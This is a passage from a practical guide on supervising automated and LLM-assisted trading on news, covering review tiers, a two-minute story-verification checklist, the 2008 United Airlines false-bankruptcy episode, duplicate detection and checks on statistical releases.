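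Firms can easily overestimate g. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data: buy when a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and sell short (bet on a fall) when it reports the opposite. When headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, the rule gained 32 basis points per trade. But many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so those simulated trades took place before the news was published. When Wang used the publication times and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. A firm that took its g from the first test would be deciding how to supervise trades that it shouldn't make.

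### What the calculation leaves out

A modest average loss can include a few very large ones. If nine false signals in ten cost 3% and the tenth costs 53%, the average is 8%, but the tenth loses $1.06 million on a $2 million order. Investors who sold Emulex near its low gave up more than 53%. A firm that could not absorb such a loss should review the trade or shrink it, even when the formula supports running it without review.

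Many orders can also go wrong together. One false post about tariffs might trigger twenty orders of $2 million each. The average profit per order stays the same, so the break-even point hardly changes, but an 8% loss across all twenty comes to $3.2 million. The firm should add up everything it would trade on one news item before it decides whether to hold the orders. A single check of the item then covers all twenty.

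The formula includes only the firm's own gains and losses. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), written by staff of banking and securities supervisors, warns that an error at a fairly small trading firm can spread through the market, partly because other algorithms react to it. Investors who sell at a distorted price lose money, and a firm that ignores their losses will automate more trades than is good for the market as a whole.

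The hardest input to estimate is p, the probability that a signal is false. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3.2% of signals are false, a firm would have to check 93 of them and find no false ones. This assumes that the signals are independent and that the future resembles the past. Forgers break both assumptions because they choose their moment and their target. A firm can test its decision with a low and a high estimate of p. If the two estimates lead to different decisions, the firm does not know enough to let the trade run at full size.

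### When to trust a model's confidence

Engineers faced a similar choice long before LLMs. In work published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow calculated when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to classify one and leave it to a person, which researchers now call the reject option. If a refusal is t times as bad as a mistake, the machine should refuse whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is below 1 − t. For example, if a refusal is a tenth as bad as a mistake, the machine should refuse whenever that probability is below 90%.

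The trading formula applies the same idea to more complicated costs. In the example, trading on a false signal loses twenty times what trading on a true one gains. The reviewer can also be wrong, and the cost of asking the reviewer depends on how fast the price moves.

Later methods, known as learning to defer, also estimate how likely the person is to be right. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, divided suspected fraud cases between a model and a team of analysts. Their system learns from past decisions how likely an analyst is to make a mistake on a given case. It then divides the cases to minimize the total cost of errors, without giving any analyst more work than they can handle. In their tests, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

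That gain is modest, and the analysts were simulated. A trade can also lose half its value while someone reviews it, which a suspected fraud case does not. A trading firm would have to add the cost of delay to the formula, and it would need records of how often its own reviewers are wrong, which a later section discusses. Still, trading desks do have limited review capacity. When there are more held orders than reviewers can handle, the firm should start with those where the formula shows the largest benefit from review.

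All these methods need well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the predictions to which a model assigns 70% confidence are correct. Dehkordi and colleagues found that the commercial models they tested were overconfident, with average gaps of 21 to 36 percentage points between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For one model, rescaling the probabilities using earlier data reduced the gap from 26 points to 15.5. These tests covered predictions of price moves over five days, so the error may differ for other questions. But a probability that is off by 15 points is of no use for a decision that depends on whether p is above or below 3.2%.

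Such a model may still be able to rank its cases. On the tenth of news items where the same model predicted the largest moves compared with its earlier predictions, shares moved before the open by 0.93 of a typical day's move in the predicted direction, compared with an average of 0.21 for all items. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than their main test. If a firm found the same pattern in its own records, it could send the weakest signals to a reviewer first without treating the model's scores as probabilities.

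A model's confidence usually concerns the meaning of a report and not its truth, so even perfect calibration would not be enough. A model can correctly classify "Norvane's chief executive has resigned" as bad news with 99% confidence even if the report is forged. The firm has to estimate the risk of a false report and the risk of a misreading separately, then combine them. If 1% of a source's reports are false and the model misreads 3% of the genuine ones, about 4% of the signals are wrong. Either risk alone would be below the 3.2% break-even point, but together they exceed it.

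A firm can use a model's stated confidence in the formula once it has compared that confidence with actual outcomes for the same kind of source and event, and corrected it. The comparison should use news that appeared after the model's release, because the model's training data may include the outcomes of older news. Removing company names does not solve this. The commercial models that Dehkordi and colleagues tested on news with the names removed could pick the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. The firm also has to repeat the comparison whenever the vendor changes the model.

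### Sorting trades into four tiers

Few firms could estimate seven inputs for every headline, so it is more practical to do the calculation in advance for broad groups of trades and assign each group to one of four tiers of oversight. The table is a suggested starting point. If a trade's source, event, size and liquidity point to different tiers, the strictest one applies.

| Tier | Source and event | Size and liquidity |
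|---|---|---|
| Run | A number in a fixed field, direct from the statistics office or the company, with a consensus to compare it with | Small order in a heavily traded share or fund |
| Run at reduced size | The same kind of item, but from a new feed or model, or with text that the software must interpret | Medium order, or fewer shares on offer than usual |
| Hold for review | A report from one news outlet; a resignation, takeover or lawsuit; wording with conditions or exceptions | Large order, or a share that would take hours to sell |
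| Never trade automatically | An anonymous post or unconfirmed rumour; follow-up coverage of an old story; an item with no date, clear company name or consensus where one is needed | Order too large to close the same day |

In the strictest tier, the software proposes no orders, and a person who wants a trade has to enter it. This tier would exclude a lot of material, since Kargarzadeh and colleagues found that 55% of the articles in their collection were follow-up coverage of a story already running.

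To decide whether to hold a trade or run it, a firm could borrow a rule from Wang's benchmark, which treats a story as confirmed when it appears in a regulatory filing, in the company's own release or in two independent outlets. The next section is on how to establish that outlets are independent.

The Norvane headline could fall into different tiers depending on its source, the data the system has, and the order. If the headline comes directly from the company, the system has the €54 million consensus, and the order is for €80,000 in a heavily traded share, the trade could run at reduced size, since the software still has to interpret the word "raises". Without the consensus, the system should not trade at all. If the only source is one website's report of what Norvane is about to announce, a reviewer should see it before the system trades.

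Limits on order size should reflect market conditions when the news comes out. Scholtus and colleagues found that even in an S&P 500 fund, one of the easiest securities to trade, the number of shares on offer began to fall about three minutes before the 10 a.m. announcements and recovered about three minutes after them. The half-spread, which is half the gap between the buying and selling prices, widened from 0.50 to 0.65 basis points. An order that is small relative to a normal day's trading may be large just after a release, and a mistaken position then costs more to close.

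The formula alone gives no reason to shrink an order, because the gains and losses shrink together. Reducing the size makes sense because the formula leaves out disasters and uncertainty about p. A firm can also split the order. Suppose it sends $400,000 of the $2 million at once and holds the remaining $1.6 million for review. If the signal is false and the trade loses 8%, the firm loses $32,000 for certain and another $128,000 only if the reviewer misses the error.

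The Senior Supervisors Group recommends similar caution with new algorithms, which it says should start with limits on prices, positions, and the number of securities and trading venues. The section on automatic limits explains how to enforce these limits.

### Is a person too slow to be useful?

Human review is largely impractical for trades on economic statistics, because nobody can review a trade that has to happen within milliseconds.

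The objection is much weaker for slower systems such as LLM agents, and for firms that trade at the open on news from the previous evening. Even where speed is essential, a firm slower than the leaders loses little by not trading. Chordia and colleagues found that a half-second delay greatly reduced returns, so a firm that trades later than that is unlikely to earn much.

People can also decide before the news arrives which sources the software may act on, how much it may trade and which events it must leave alone. Many trading desks already work this way. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, traders adjust an algorithm within certain boundaries, and the algorithm generates the orders. All the market participants the IMF consulted for a 2024 report expected people to stay involved for the next three to five years, especially in large investment decisions, while models worked within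 predefined rules.

LLM agents can follow rules of this kind. When Wang told an agent built on GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. But a model may not follow an instruction in its prompt, and Wang and Saxena showed how easily false news can change an agent's decisions. The tiers therefore belong in separate software that checks each order the agent proposes.

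A list of approved sources, however carefully chosen in advance, cannot keep out every forgery. The Emulex and AP forgeries both arrived through genuine channels that a sensible list might well have included. If it had, only a cap on the size of the trade would have limited the damage.

A trading desk will also tend to move more trades into the automatic tiers over time, because it sees the cost of waiting every day and the cost of a forgery perhaps once in several years. Someone outside the desk should have to approve each move. The Senior Supervisors Group recommends that risk managers have the power to delay or decline trading they consider too risky until senior management has reviewed it.

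## Checking a company news story before trading on it

When a firm holds a trade for review, the reviewer has to find out quickly whether the story behind it is true, new, and about the company named in the order. The procedure below takes two minutes. If the reviewer has no answer by then, the order stays on hold, because releasing it automatically would let through orders based on the stories that are hardest to check.

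### Seven checks in two minutes

The times are suggestions, and a desk should adjust them after timing its own reviewers. Software can fetch most of the material before the reviewer opens the ticket.

The reviewer first checks the original publisher and the channel, which takes about 15 seconds. The feed's provenance record shows who wrote the item, which service carried it and when it arrived. The reviewer then opens the publisher's site from a saved bookmark, never from the link in the item. If the site doesn't carry the story, the trade stops. In April 1999, a fake Bloomberg web page announced a takeover of PairGain Technologies. The shares rose by more than 30% before the hoax was exposed and still closed 10.3% higher, as Carvalho, Klagge and Moench recount in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (2009).

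A story's prominent position is not proof of its accuracy or importance. *Front Page News* (Fedyk, 2017) compared front-page articles on the Bloomberg terminal, a data screen that many professional traders use, with similar articles elsewhere on it. Finance professionals could not tell the two groups apart by their content, yet front-page articles were followed by 280% more trading and 180% larger price changes in the first ten minutes after they appeared.

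The reviewer has 20 seconds to find out when the story was first published. A web page may display today's date above an article from years ago, so the reviewer searches a news archive for an unusual sentence from the story and looks for clues such as an outdated share price. The trade does not go ahead if the search finds an earlier copy or if nobody can establish the story's date. Even a true story may repeat old news. Carvalho and colleagues cite a front-page New York Times article that sent EntreMed's shares sharply higher. It reported a scientific discovery that *Nature* and a less prominent Times article had covered more than five months earlier.

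A reviewer can match the story to the right legal entity and security in 10 seconds if the ticket shows the company's full name beside the security's identifier. In *Artificial Intelligence/ Natural Stupidity*, the financial engineer Emanuel Derman repeats the economist Steve Ross's example of important news about MCI, a $100 billion telephone company, that also moved the shares of an unrelated $300 million company because investors confused the two. The reviewer stops the trade if the story and the security don't match. If the story is about a subsidiary, the reviewer holds the trade until they know how much of the group that subsidiary represents.

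The reviewer next spends 20 seconds looking for the company's statement in the regulator's filing database, the exchange's announcement service and the company's website. If the statement contradicts the story, the reviewer stops the trade. If there is no statement, the decision depends on the event. Quarterly results come from the company, so the reviewer should stop a trade based on results the company hasn't published. But American companies have four business days to report a bankruptcy to the SEC, so a bankruptcy story may still be true if the company hasn't filed anything. The bankruptcy court's register of cases is a better place to check.

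If the company itself has published the news, the reviewer can skip the search for independent corroboration. Otherwise the reviewer searches several news agencies for the story, which takes 20 seconds. The trade stops if nobody else has the story or if every other report cites the first one. Some true exclusives will fail this check, and the firm will miss the chance to trade on them.

Checking a live quote and the exchange's list of halted shares takes 10 seconds. The reviewer compares any price mentioned in the story with the market price, which would have exposed Bloomberg's mistaken flash about Nordea. The trade does not go ahead if the share is halted or if its price has already moved too far for the trade to make sense. A price move in the direction of the story does not confirm it, because the people trading may have read the same story.

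The reviewer spends the last 15 seconds of checking on the company's history, looking for an earlier event that resembles the news and for anything that makes the news implausible. If the news conflicts with that history and the reviewer can't explain why, they stop the trade. They use the remaining 10 seconds to record the decision.

### The company history file

Nobody can research a company's past in 15 seconds, so an analyst has to prepare a file on it in advance. The file should fit on one screen and link each entry to its source document.

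| Entry | What the analyst records | What it helps a reviewer notice |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcies and restructurings | Filing date, court, date of exit | An old filing that someone reports as new |
| Name and ticker changes | Each name and ticker, with its first and last day | News about a predecessor or an unrelated company |
| Share splits | Ratio and effective date | A share price from before the split |
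| Restatements | Original figure, corrected figure, date of each | A comparison with a figure the company has withdrawn |
| Guidance record | Every profit forecast and its date | A "raised" forecast that merely repeats the last one |
| Pending litigation and deals | Parties, current stage, next deadline | An old ruling or offer that looks like the latest step |
| Debt maturities | Amounts, due dates, available cash | Whether a sudden default is plausible |
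| Scheduled events | Results, shareholder meetings, court dates | Results that appear on the wrong day |
| Earlier false reports | The claim, its channel, the time of the denial | A hoax that someone is using again |

Each entry in the file needs the date of the event and the date the public learned of it. Suppose Norvane reported a 2024 profit of €41 million in February 2025 and corrected it to €36 million in June. A March 2025 article that gives €41 million was right when it appeared, but an article published after the correction that still compares this year's profit with €41 million is wrong. If the file held only the latest figure, the March article would look false, and there would be no record of where the later article's wrong figure came from.

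Dates also keep later reviews fair. To judge whether a reviewer should have rejected a trade in March 2025, the firm needs the file as it stood that day. Tests of the software on past news must also use only what was available on each date, because a program given the June correction in March would have information that no trader had then.

A company's ticker can change, so a search under today's ticker alone could miss older news. United Airlines' parent company traded as UAUA in 2008, and its successor has traded as UAL since a merger in 2010.

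### United Airlines, September 2008

On December 10, 2002, the Chicago Tribune published an article about the bankruptcy of UAL Corp., the parent company of United Airlines. UAL left bankruptcy in February 2006. In the early hours of Sunday, September 7, 2008, a link to the old article appeared in a list of popular business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper. Google's news crawler followed the link at 1:36 a.m. New York time. Google's Josh Cohen explained in *Update on United Airlines story* (2008) that Google News indexed the article as new because it lacked the usual dateline and the page displayed that day's date.

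On Monday a reporter for Income Securities Advisors, a financial information publisher, searched Google for "bankruptcy 2008", according to McClatchy Newspapers' *How an online time warp blindsided United Airlines* (2008). The story was the first result, and the reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals. The timeline also draws on a study by Carvalho and colleagues, all then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and on *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008) from the journalism magazine CJR.

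| New York time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 | The market opens | $12.17 |
| 10:53 | The summary goes out: "United Airlines files for Ch. 11 to cut costs" | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The steep fall begins | About $11.50 a minute earlier |
| 10:59 | Bloomberg News reports the fall without giving a reason | Falling |
| 11:00 | The shares reach their low, 76% below Friday's close of $12.30 | $3.00 |
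| 11:06 | Bloomberg News reports United's denial | Recovering |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:08 | Bloomberg removes the summary | Halted |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg says the story dates from December 2002 | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| 4:00 | The market closes, with the shares down 11.2% | $10.92 |

The accounts disagree about some of these times. Richard Lehmann, the president of Income Securities Advisors, said the summary went online at 10:55. Carvalho and colleagues put the headline with United's denial at 11:16, ten minutes later than CJR does.

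If a reviewer had opened the item at 10:53, the first check, on the source, would probably not have stopped the trade. Bloomberg marked the summary as coming from an outside contributor, but the summary linked to the Sun-Sentinel, a real newspaper whose site did carry the article. The date check would have shown by about 10:53:35 that the article was old. It gave United's share price as 97 cents, while the shares were trading near $12, and readers' comments below it were dated 2002. Rejecting the item then would have stopped the trade more than three minutes before the steep fall, and there would still have been time to reject it if the summary appeared at 10:55.

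Checking whether anyone else was reporting the story would also have worked. When Lehmann's phone began to ring, he searched Bloomberg and saw that "we were the only ones reporting this". His firm does not originate news, so he knew something was wrong and asked Bloomberg to remove the item. By the time Bloomberg removed it, the shares had hit their low.

Other checks would have helped less. The story named the right company and the right security. The history file would have shown the 2002 bankruptcy, a strong hint that the story was old, but a second bankruptcy would still have been plausible because United had just reported a quarterly loss of $2.7 billion. It was less plausible given United's announcement in July that a deal with Chase Bank would bring in $600 million and free up another $350 million. A reviewer who first looked at 11:00 would have seen a share price that seemed to confirm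 the bankruptcy.

Nasdaq let the trades stand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). A firm that sold 10,000 shares at the low and bought them back when trading resumed would have lost about $82,500.

### The lasting effect on the price

The denial did not bring the price all the way back. Carvalho and colleagues estimated where United's shares would have traded without the false story. They used six months of earlier prices to measure how the shares usually moved with the stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil, then applied those relationships to the days after September 8.

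For the rest of that week the shares were on average 19% below the estimate. They came within its normal margin of error only during the sixth trading session and reached the estimate on the seventh. Shares of American, Continental, Delta and US Airways also fell. They were down 25.6% to 31.8% at their lowest and closed down 2.5% to 5.3%.

Carvalho and colleagues looked for an explanation but didn't find one. Trading in United's shares was no thinner than usual afterwards, and adding the health of the financial sector to the model didn't change the result, although Lehman Brothers collapsed a week later. However, their method attributes every unusual movement in United's shares to the false story, including any caused by other news about the company. The study also covers only one case, but the Emulex and PairGain hoaxes are consistent with its finding, since each share's net movement that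 day was in the direction the false news had pushed it.

Proof that a story is false is a good reason to cancel a sale, but not to buy at once. A trader who bought United shares at $11.25 when trading resumed was down 19% three days later, when the price fell as low as $9.12.

### Who or what sold United?

Lehmann blamed computerised trading, in which a falling price sets off further sell orders. Derman discusses a stronger claim from the New York Times, that programs had read the story and sold United's shares before other programs joined in as the market fell. He doubted that anyone would let a machine trade on news without a person glancing at the story first, and he thought people had started the selling.

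The timing supports Derman. The story had been on the web for about 33 hours, and CJR notes that the shares had moved very little in the 83 minutes of Monday's trading before the summary reached Bloomberg's terminals. Software that traded on newspaper websites or Google News would have sold at the open, and software that read Bloomberg's feed would have sold within seconds of the summary appearing. The steep fall instead began two to four minutes after it appeared, long enough for people to read it and act.

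Carvalho and colleagues also cite a study by Lei and Li, who found that during the fall traders used many intermarket sweep orders, which take the available shares on several exchanges at once. Trades became more frequent but not larger, which is consistent with software executing the orders. This pattern doesn't show whether a person or a program had decided to sell. Software probably sped up the fall, but nobody has shown that software started it.

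### How software recognises an old story

An archive search would have found the 2002 article, and software can run such a search on every item that arrives. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and counts how many shingles two texts share. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of distinct shingles in the two texts. It ranges from 0 for texts that share no shingles to 1 for identical texts.

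Suppose the archive holds this sentence from 2023: "Norvane Pumps cut its profit forecast on Monday after weak orders." It comes back without its date: "Norvane Pumps cut its profit forecast after weak orders." With three-word shingles, the old sentence has nine and the new one has seven. They share five:

- Norvane Pumps cut
- Pumps cut its
- cut its profit
- its profit forecast
- after weak orders

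Together the sentences contain 9 + 7 − 5 = 11 different shingles, so the similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. Removing two words has cut the similarity by more than half, but the same edit would reduce it far less in a full article.

Comparing a new item with millions of old ones in this way is slow, so large systems use a shortcut called MinHash. It reduces each text to a fixed set of numbers, chosen so that the share of numbers two texts have in common estimates their Jaccard similarity. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of how to clean training text for language models, uses 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. It compares two texts more closely only if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, and treats them as duplicates above a similarity of 0.8. For two texts with similarity s, the chance of a closer comparison is

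1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

That is 92% when s is 0.8, but less than 0.1% when s is 0.3.

Many copied news stories score low on text similarity. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) used 27,210 American newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977 in which people had identified the copies. Two versions of the same original article had an average similarity of only 0.30 when compared by three-word shingles (overlapping sequences of three words), because editors had shortened the text and scanning had introduced errors. On a scale where 100 means perfect grouping, hashing scored 73.7, while neural networks trained to recognise copies scored 91.5 and 93.7. Hashing should do better on today's digital feeds, which contain no scanning errors, but editors still cut and rewrite stories.

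A firm that buys or builds a duplicate detector should check how it handles short items. The nine-word headline about United had seven shingles, while a 500-word article has 498. Even if all seven appeared in the article, the similarity would be 7/498, or 0.014. The detector should follow the link and compare the full article, or measure what share of the short item's shingles appear in the old text. In the Norvane example, that share is 5/7, or 71%.

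Old facts are harder to catch when they are reworded, as in the recombined articles that Fedyk and Hodson studied. False alarms also occur because companies reuse the wording of their quarterly announcements, so a new result can look like a copy of the last one. When a story matches an earlier one, the reviewer should therefore check the dates and figures.

### Why copied reports count as one source

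By 11:00 on the day United's shares crashed, a reader could have found the bankruptcy story under the names of the Chicago Tribune, the Sun-Sentinel, Google News and Income Securities Advisors, but all four versions came from a single 2002 article.

Copying is normal in the news business. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) notes that local outlets republish articles from the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters in full or nearly in full. *b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (2009) adds that outlets often copy AP stories with only slight changes or a new byline.

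A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose 5% of reports of a certain kind are false. A second outlet that does its own reporting would confirm 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. After its confirmation, the chance that the report is false drops to

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.65%.

An outlet that merely copies would repeat true and false reports equally often, so the chance stays at 5%, however many outlets join in.

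The reviewer looks for signs that one report is based on the other, such as the words "according to" or "citing", an agency credit, or shared quotations or mistakes. A report counts as a second source if its journalist spoke to the company, read the court filing or has their own named source. If the reviewer can't tell, they count the two reports as one source.

### LLM research assistants

LLM research assistants can search company filings and summarise the results, so an analyst could use one to build the history file and a reviewer could ask it about a breaking story. They have improved at this, but their scores depend heavily on the task.

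The testing company Vals AI tests AI models on the kind of questions junior financial analysts answer. In its 2025 test, the best model got 48.3% right, according to The Decoder. Vals AI then wrote a harder test, so later scores aren't directly comparable. On the harder test, the best model in June scored 57.86% with partial credit, and no model answered more than 46% of the questions perfectly, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026). By August 19, the leading scores on these two measures were 60.60% and 50.88%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by AllMind, which sells research software.

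A reviewer's questions resemble the easier parts of this test. The best scores in August were 79.1% for comparing results with forecasts and 34.5% for building financial models. But the models tested had up to two hours for each question.

Newer models rarely copy a number wrongly, but they more often attach a correct number to the wrong company, item, period or unit. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about SEC filings. About 99% of the numbers from Claude and GPT passed a check of digits and arithmetic, and about 94% of Claude's and 95% of GPT's were also matched to the right company, item, period and unit. For DeepSeek, 95% passed the digits and arithmetic check and 85% were also matched correctly.

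One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group, while the whole group held 2,854,645. Questions about group holdings like this were the hardest, and the models matched fewer than half of their numbers to the right facts. On ordinary financial statements, Claude and GPT made this kind of mistake in less than 2% of their claims. Each model answered each question only once, in a fixed setup with limited search, so another product could do better or worse.

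Even when few claims are wrong, many long summaries can contain at least one error. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI systems write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official documents. Depending on the system, between 1.17% and 1.77% of the claims contradicted those documents, but between 37% and 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. If errors were independent and 1.3% of claims were wrong, a short company history with ten claims would contain a mistake about 12% of the time.

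The true error rate may be higher, because the checking software could not settle another 5% to 11% of the claims. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with placeholders for the results of one of its audits. However, people confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they reviewed.

The most dangerous mistake in that study for a news reviewer is a false statement that something does not exist. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, produced 132 false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. One memo on the retailer Home Depot contained three such statements about sales growth, which the company had reported as 0.8% in its results announcement. A reviewer who asks whether a company has ever been bankrupt could likewise be told, wrongly, that it has not.

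Models often answer questions about companies incorrectly because their search misses the relevant passages. In Jiang, Chen and colleagues' *Fin-RATE* (2026), human experts correctly answered 86% of questions that follow one company over several years. The best model, GPT-5 with web search, answered only 44% correctly even when the researchers supplied the right passages. When the systems had to find the passages themselves, none of the four models tested exceeded 27% on any type of question. Newer models should do better, but they still can't report a bankruptcy if their search misses it. Giving the wrong year was another common error. One model recalled two percentages correctly but swapped their years.

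A link alone does not show that a claim is supported. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these models and agents cite are invented. It also describes an earlier test in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of OpenAI Deep Research's citations and 94% of those from Claude with search.

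A firm should require every claim in an assistant's summary to link to the supporting passage in the original document, with the filing date visible. The reviewer should open the passage and check the company, item, period and unit, and whether the figure covers the whole group. They should disregard any claim without a link. If the assistant claims that something is absent, it should list the documents it searched, and the reviewer should still treat the question as open.

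A reviewer needs perhaps ten seconds to open a passage and read it properly, so one with two minutes can check only a few. The assistant is more useful the evening before, when it can draft entries for the history file and an analyst has time to open every passage.

### Check sheet for a two-minute review

The clock starts when the reviewer opens the ticket. The order goes out only if nothing in the last two columns applies.

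| Clock | Check | Reject the order if | Keep it on hold if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Publisher and channel | The publisher has withdrawn or denied the story | The publisher's own site does not carry it |
| 0:15–0:35 | First publication date | An earlier copy exists and the new one adds nothing | Nobody can establish the date |
| 0:35–0:45 | Company and security | The story concerns another company | It concerns a subsidiary, or the name is ambiguous |
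| 0:45–1:05 | The company's own statement | A filing or announcement contradicts the story | The company should have published this news and has not |
| 1:05–1:25 | Independent corroboration (skip if the company published the news) | The report that the others copied is false | There is one source, or the others copy it |
| 1:25–1:35 | Price, volume and halts | The price has moved too far for the trade to make sense | Trading has halted, or a price in the story is wrong |
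| 1:35–1:50 | Company history | The file shows the same event at an earlier date | The story conflicts with the file and nothing explains why |
| 1:50–2:00 | Decision | | Any question is still open |

The reviewer records the decision, the reason and the documents they opened. If they release only part of the order, they also record the new size.

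## Checking a statistical release before trading on it

Statistics offices announce the exact time of a release well in advance, whereas company news often arrives without warning. Prices adjust to the figure within seconds, too fast for the two-minute check used for company stories, so most of the checking has to happen the day before.

### How a statistic reaches a trader

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the country's jobs and inflation figures. Its calendar lists the date and time of each release, usually 8:30 or 10:00 a.m. in Washington. Until then the figures are under embargo, so nobody who has them may pass them on. At the release time, BLS copies the files from its internal servers to its public website. Programs can also collect the data through a BLS interface, and commercial vendors copy the main figures into machine-readable news. Two vendors with the same number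 count as one source, but comparing them can reveal a copying error.

The release calendar can change at short notice. On a Friday in September 2025, BLS postponed an annual report on consumer spending that was due the following Tuesday, at first without giving a reason, according to Axios' *Bureau of Labor Statistics postpones key data report* (2025). A desk should check the calendar again on the morning of a release.

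Figures can also come out at the wrong time. The Department of Labor (DOL) Office of Inspector General's audit *BLS Reduced Risk of Improper Disclosure of Essential Economic Information* (2026) reconstructs two such failures from 2024. On May 15, BLS was due to publish the Consumer Price Index (CPI), the best-known measure of American inflation, at 8:30. A contractor was supposed to start the copying software at 8:00, when a block on one automatic task took effect, but started it at 7:58, and the inflation tables went online at 7:59. Firewall rules should have stopped the transfer, but the new software used another route. A BLS specialist noticed at 8:19, and the commissioner heard at around 8:55, after the official release. Mutikani reports that she later said the Treasury market had not moved noticeably that day.

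On August 21, BLS published a closely watched revision of its jobs data 34 minutes late. During the delay, its staff gave the figure to people who phoned or emailed, because an informal policy let them share data once the scheduled time had passed. A correct figure was therefore circulating before it appeared on the BLS website. BLS now blocks copying to the public server before 8:30 for its morning releases, and its staff wait for an "all clear" before answering questions.

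A larger leak happened in Britain on November 26, 2025. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the official forecasts that accompany the budget, uploaded its forecast to what its staff believed was a private part of its website. The file's address followed the pattern of earlier ones, so people could guess it (BBC, 2025). *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026), a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), found 534 attempts to open the file before it existed. Software probably made 520 of them, trying every 60 to 90 seconds for much of the time. The first download came at 11:35:17, and Reuters sent an alert with figures from the document at 11:41, almost two hours before the finance minister finished the budget speech. The first investigation counted 43 downloads, but fuller records showed at least 24,701.

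The leaked figures in these cases were genuine, but software can't distinguish a leak from a forgery, and a lawyer must decide whether a firm may trade on a leak. A news-trading system should therefore reject any figure that arrives before its scheduled time.

An official address also doesn't guarantee that a figure is current. In spring 2026 a test server in the bls.gov domain had a copy of BLS's *Economic News Releases* page with old figures, including a payroll gain of 139,000 "in May". The entries began with labels such as "CPI Legacy Test", which a person would notice but a program looking for a number might skip. The system should therefore check the month the figure refers to as well as the address. It also needs an up-to-date list of official addresses, which can change. The NCSC advised the OBR to publish on GOV.UK, and the OBR's *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal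 outlook publication error* (2026) describes interim arrangements that use both GOV.UK and the OBR's own site.

### Measuring the surprise

For a statistic, as for Norvane's profit forecast, the formula is

surprise = (published figure − consensus) / standard deviation of past differences.

Dividing a forecast miss by the standard deviation of past misses makes different statistics comparable. A miss of 60,000 jobs is ordinary if forecasters usually miss by that much, but unusually large if they usually miss by 10,000.

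The choice of past data matters a lot. If forecasters usually miss by about 60,000 jobs, one month in ten years with a miss of 10 million raises the standard deviation of the misses to more than 900,000, and no ordinary jobs report would then count as a surprise. The desk should exclude such months or use a measure they affect less, such as the median size of past misses.

The formula also ignores how much forecasters disagree this time. Suppose the consensus for new jobs is 80,000 and the published figure is 20,000. If every forecast was between 70,000 and 90,000, the figure surprised everyone. If half the forecasters said 20,000 and the other half 140,000, the consensus is still 80,000, but half of them were exactly right. The formula gives the same surprise in both cases, although the second is a much weaker guide to how prices will move. A desk can also require the figure to fall outside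 the range of most forecasts.

There may also be more than one consensus forecast. For the July 2025 jobs report, CME Group (2025), which runs futures exchanges, cited a survey with a consensus of 110,000 new jobs. RealPage's *U.S. Labor Market Weaker Than Previously Reported* (2025) put expectations at roughly 100,000 to 115,000. BLS published 73,000. With a standard deviation of 60,000, the surprise would be −0.45 against the lowest forecast and −0.70 against the highest. A system that trades at −0.5 would sell or do nothing depending on which vendor the firm used.

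### One payroll figure, read three ways

In this invented example, the consensus forecast is that employers added 80,000 jobs last month, and past differences between the consensus and the published figure have a standard deviation of 60,000. The agency publishes 20,000. It also says that 45,000 workers were on a temporary strike, and it lowers its figures for the two previous months by a total of 110,000.

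| Included in the calculation | Calculation, in thousands | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | (20 − 80) / 60 | −1.0 |
| Headline figure with the strikers added back | (20 + 45 − 80) / 60 | −0.25 |
| The same, with revisions | (20 + 45 − 80 − 110) / 100 | −1.25 |

The last row needs its own standard deviation because the headline surprise and the revisions together vary more than the surprise alone. The example uses an assumed value of 100,000.

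A rule that sells share-index futures at −1.0 or below uses only the first row, so it sells within milliseconds. Here the revisions happen to support the sale. If they had raised the earlier months by 110,000, the rule would still have sold, even though the report as a whole would have been better than expected.

A language model's decision would depend on how much of the report it receives. In BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026), the jobs report for February 2026, the strike is in the first paragraph, while the revisions come much later, after wages and working hours. A model that receives only the opening would have information about the strike but not the revisions. It might classify the weakness as temporary and not trade the futures. With the full text it might well sell, though several seconds after the rule.

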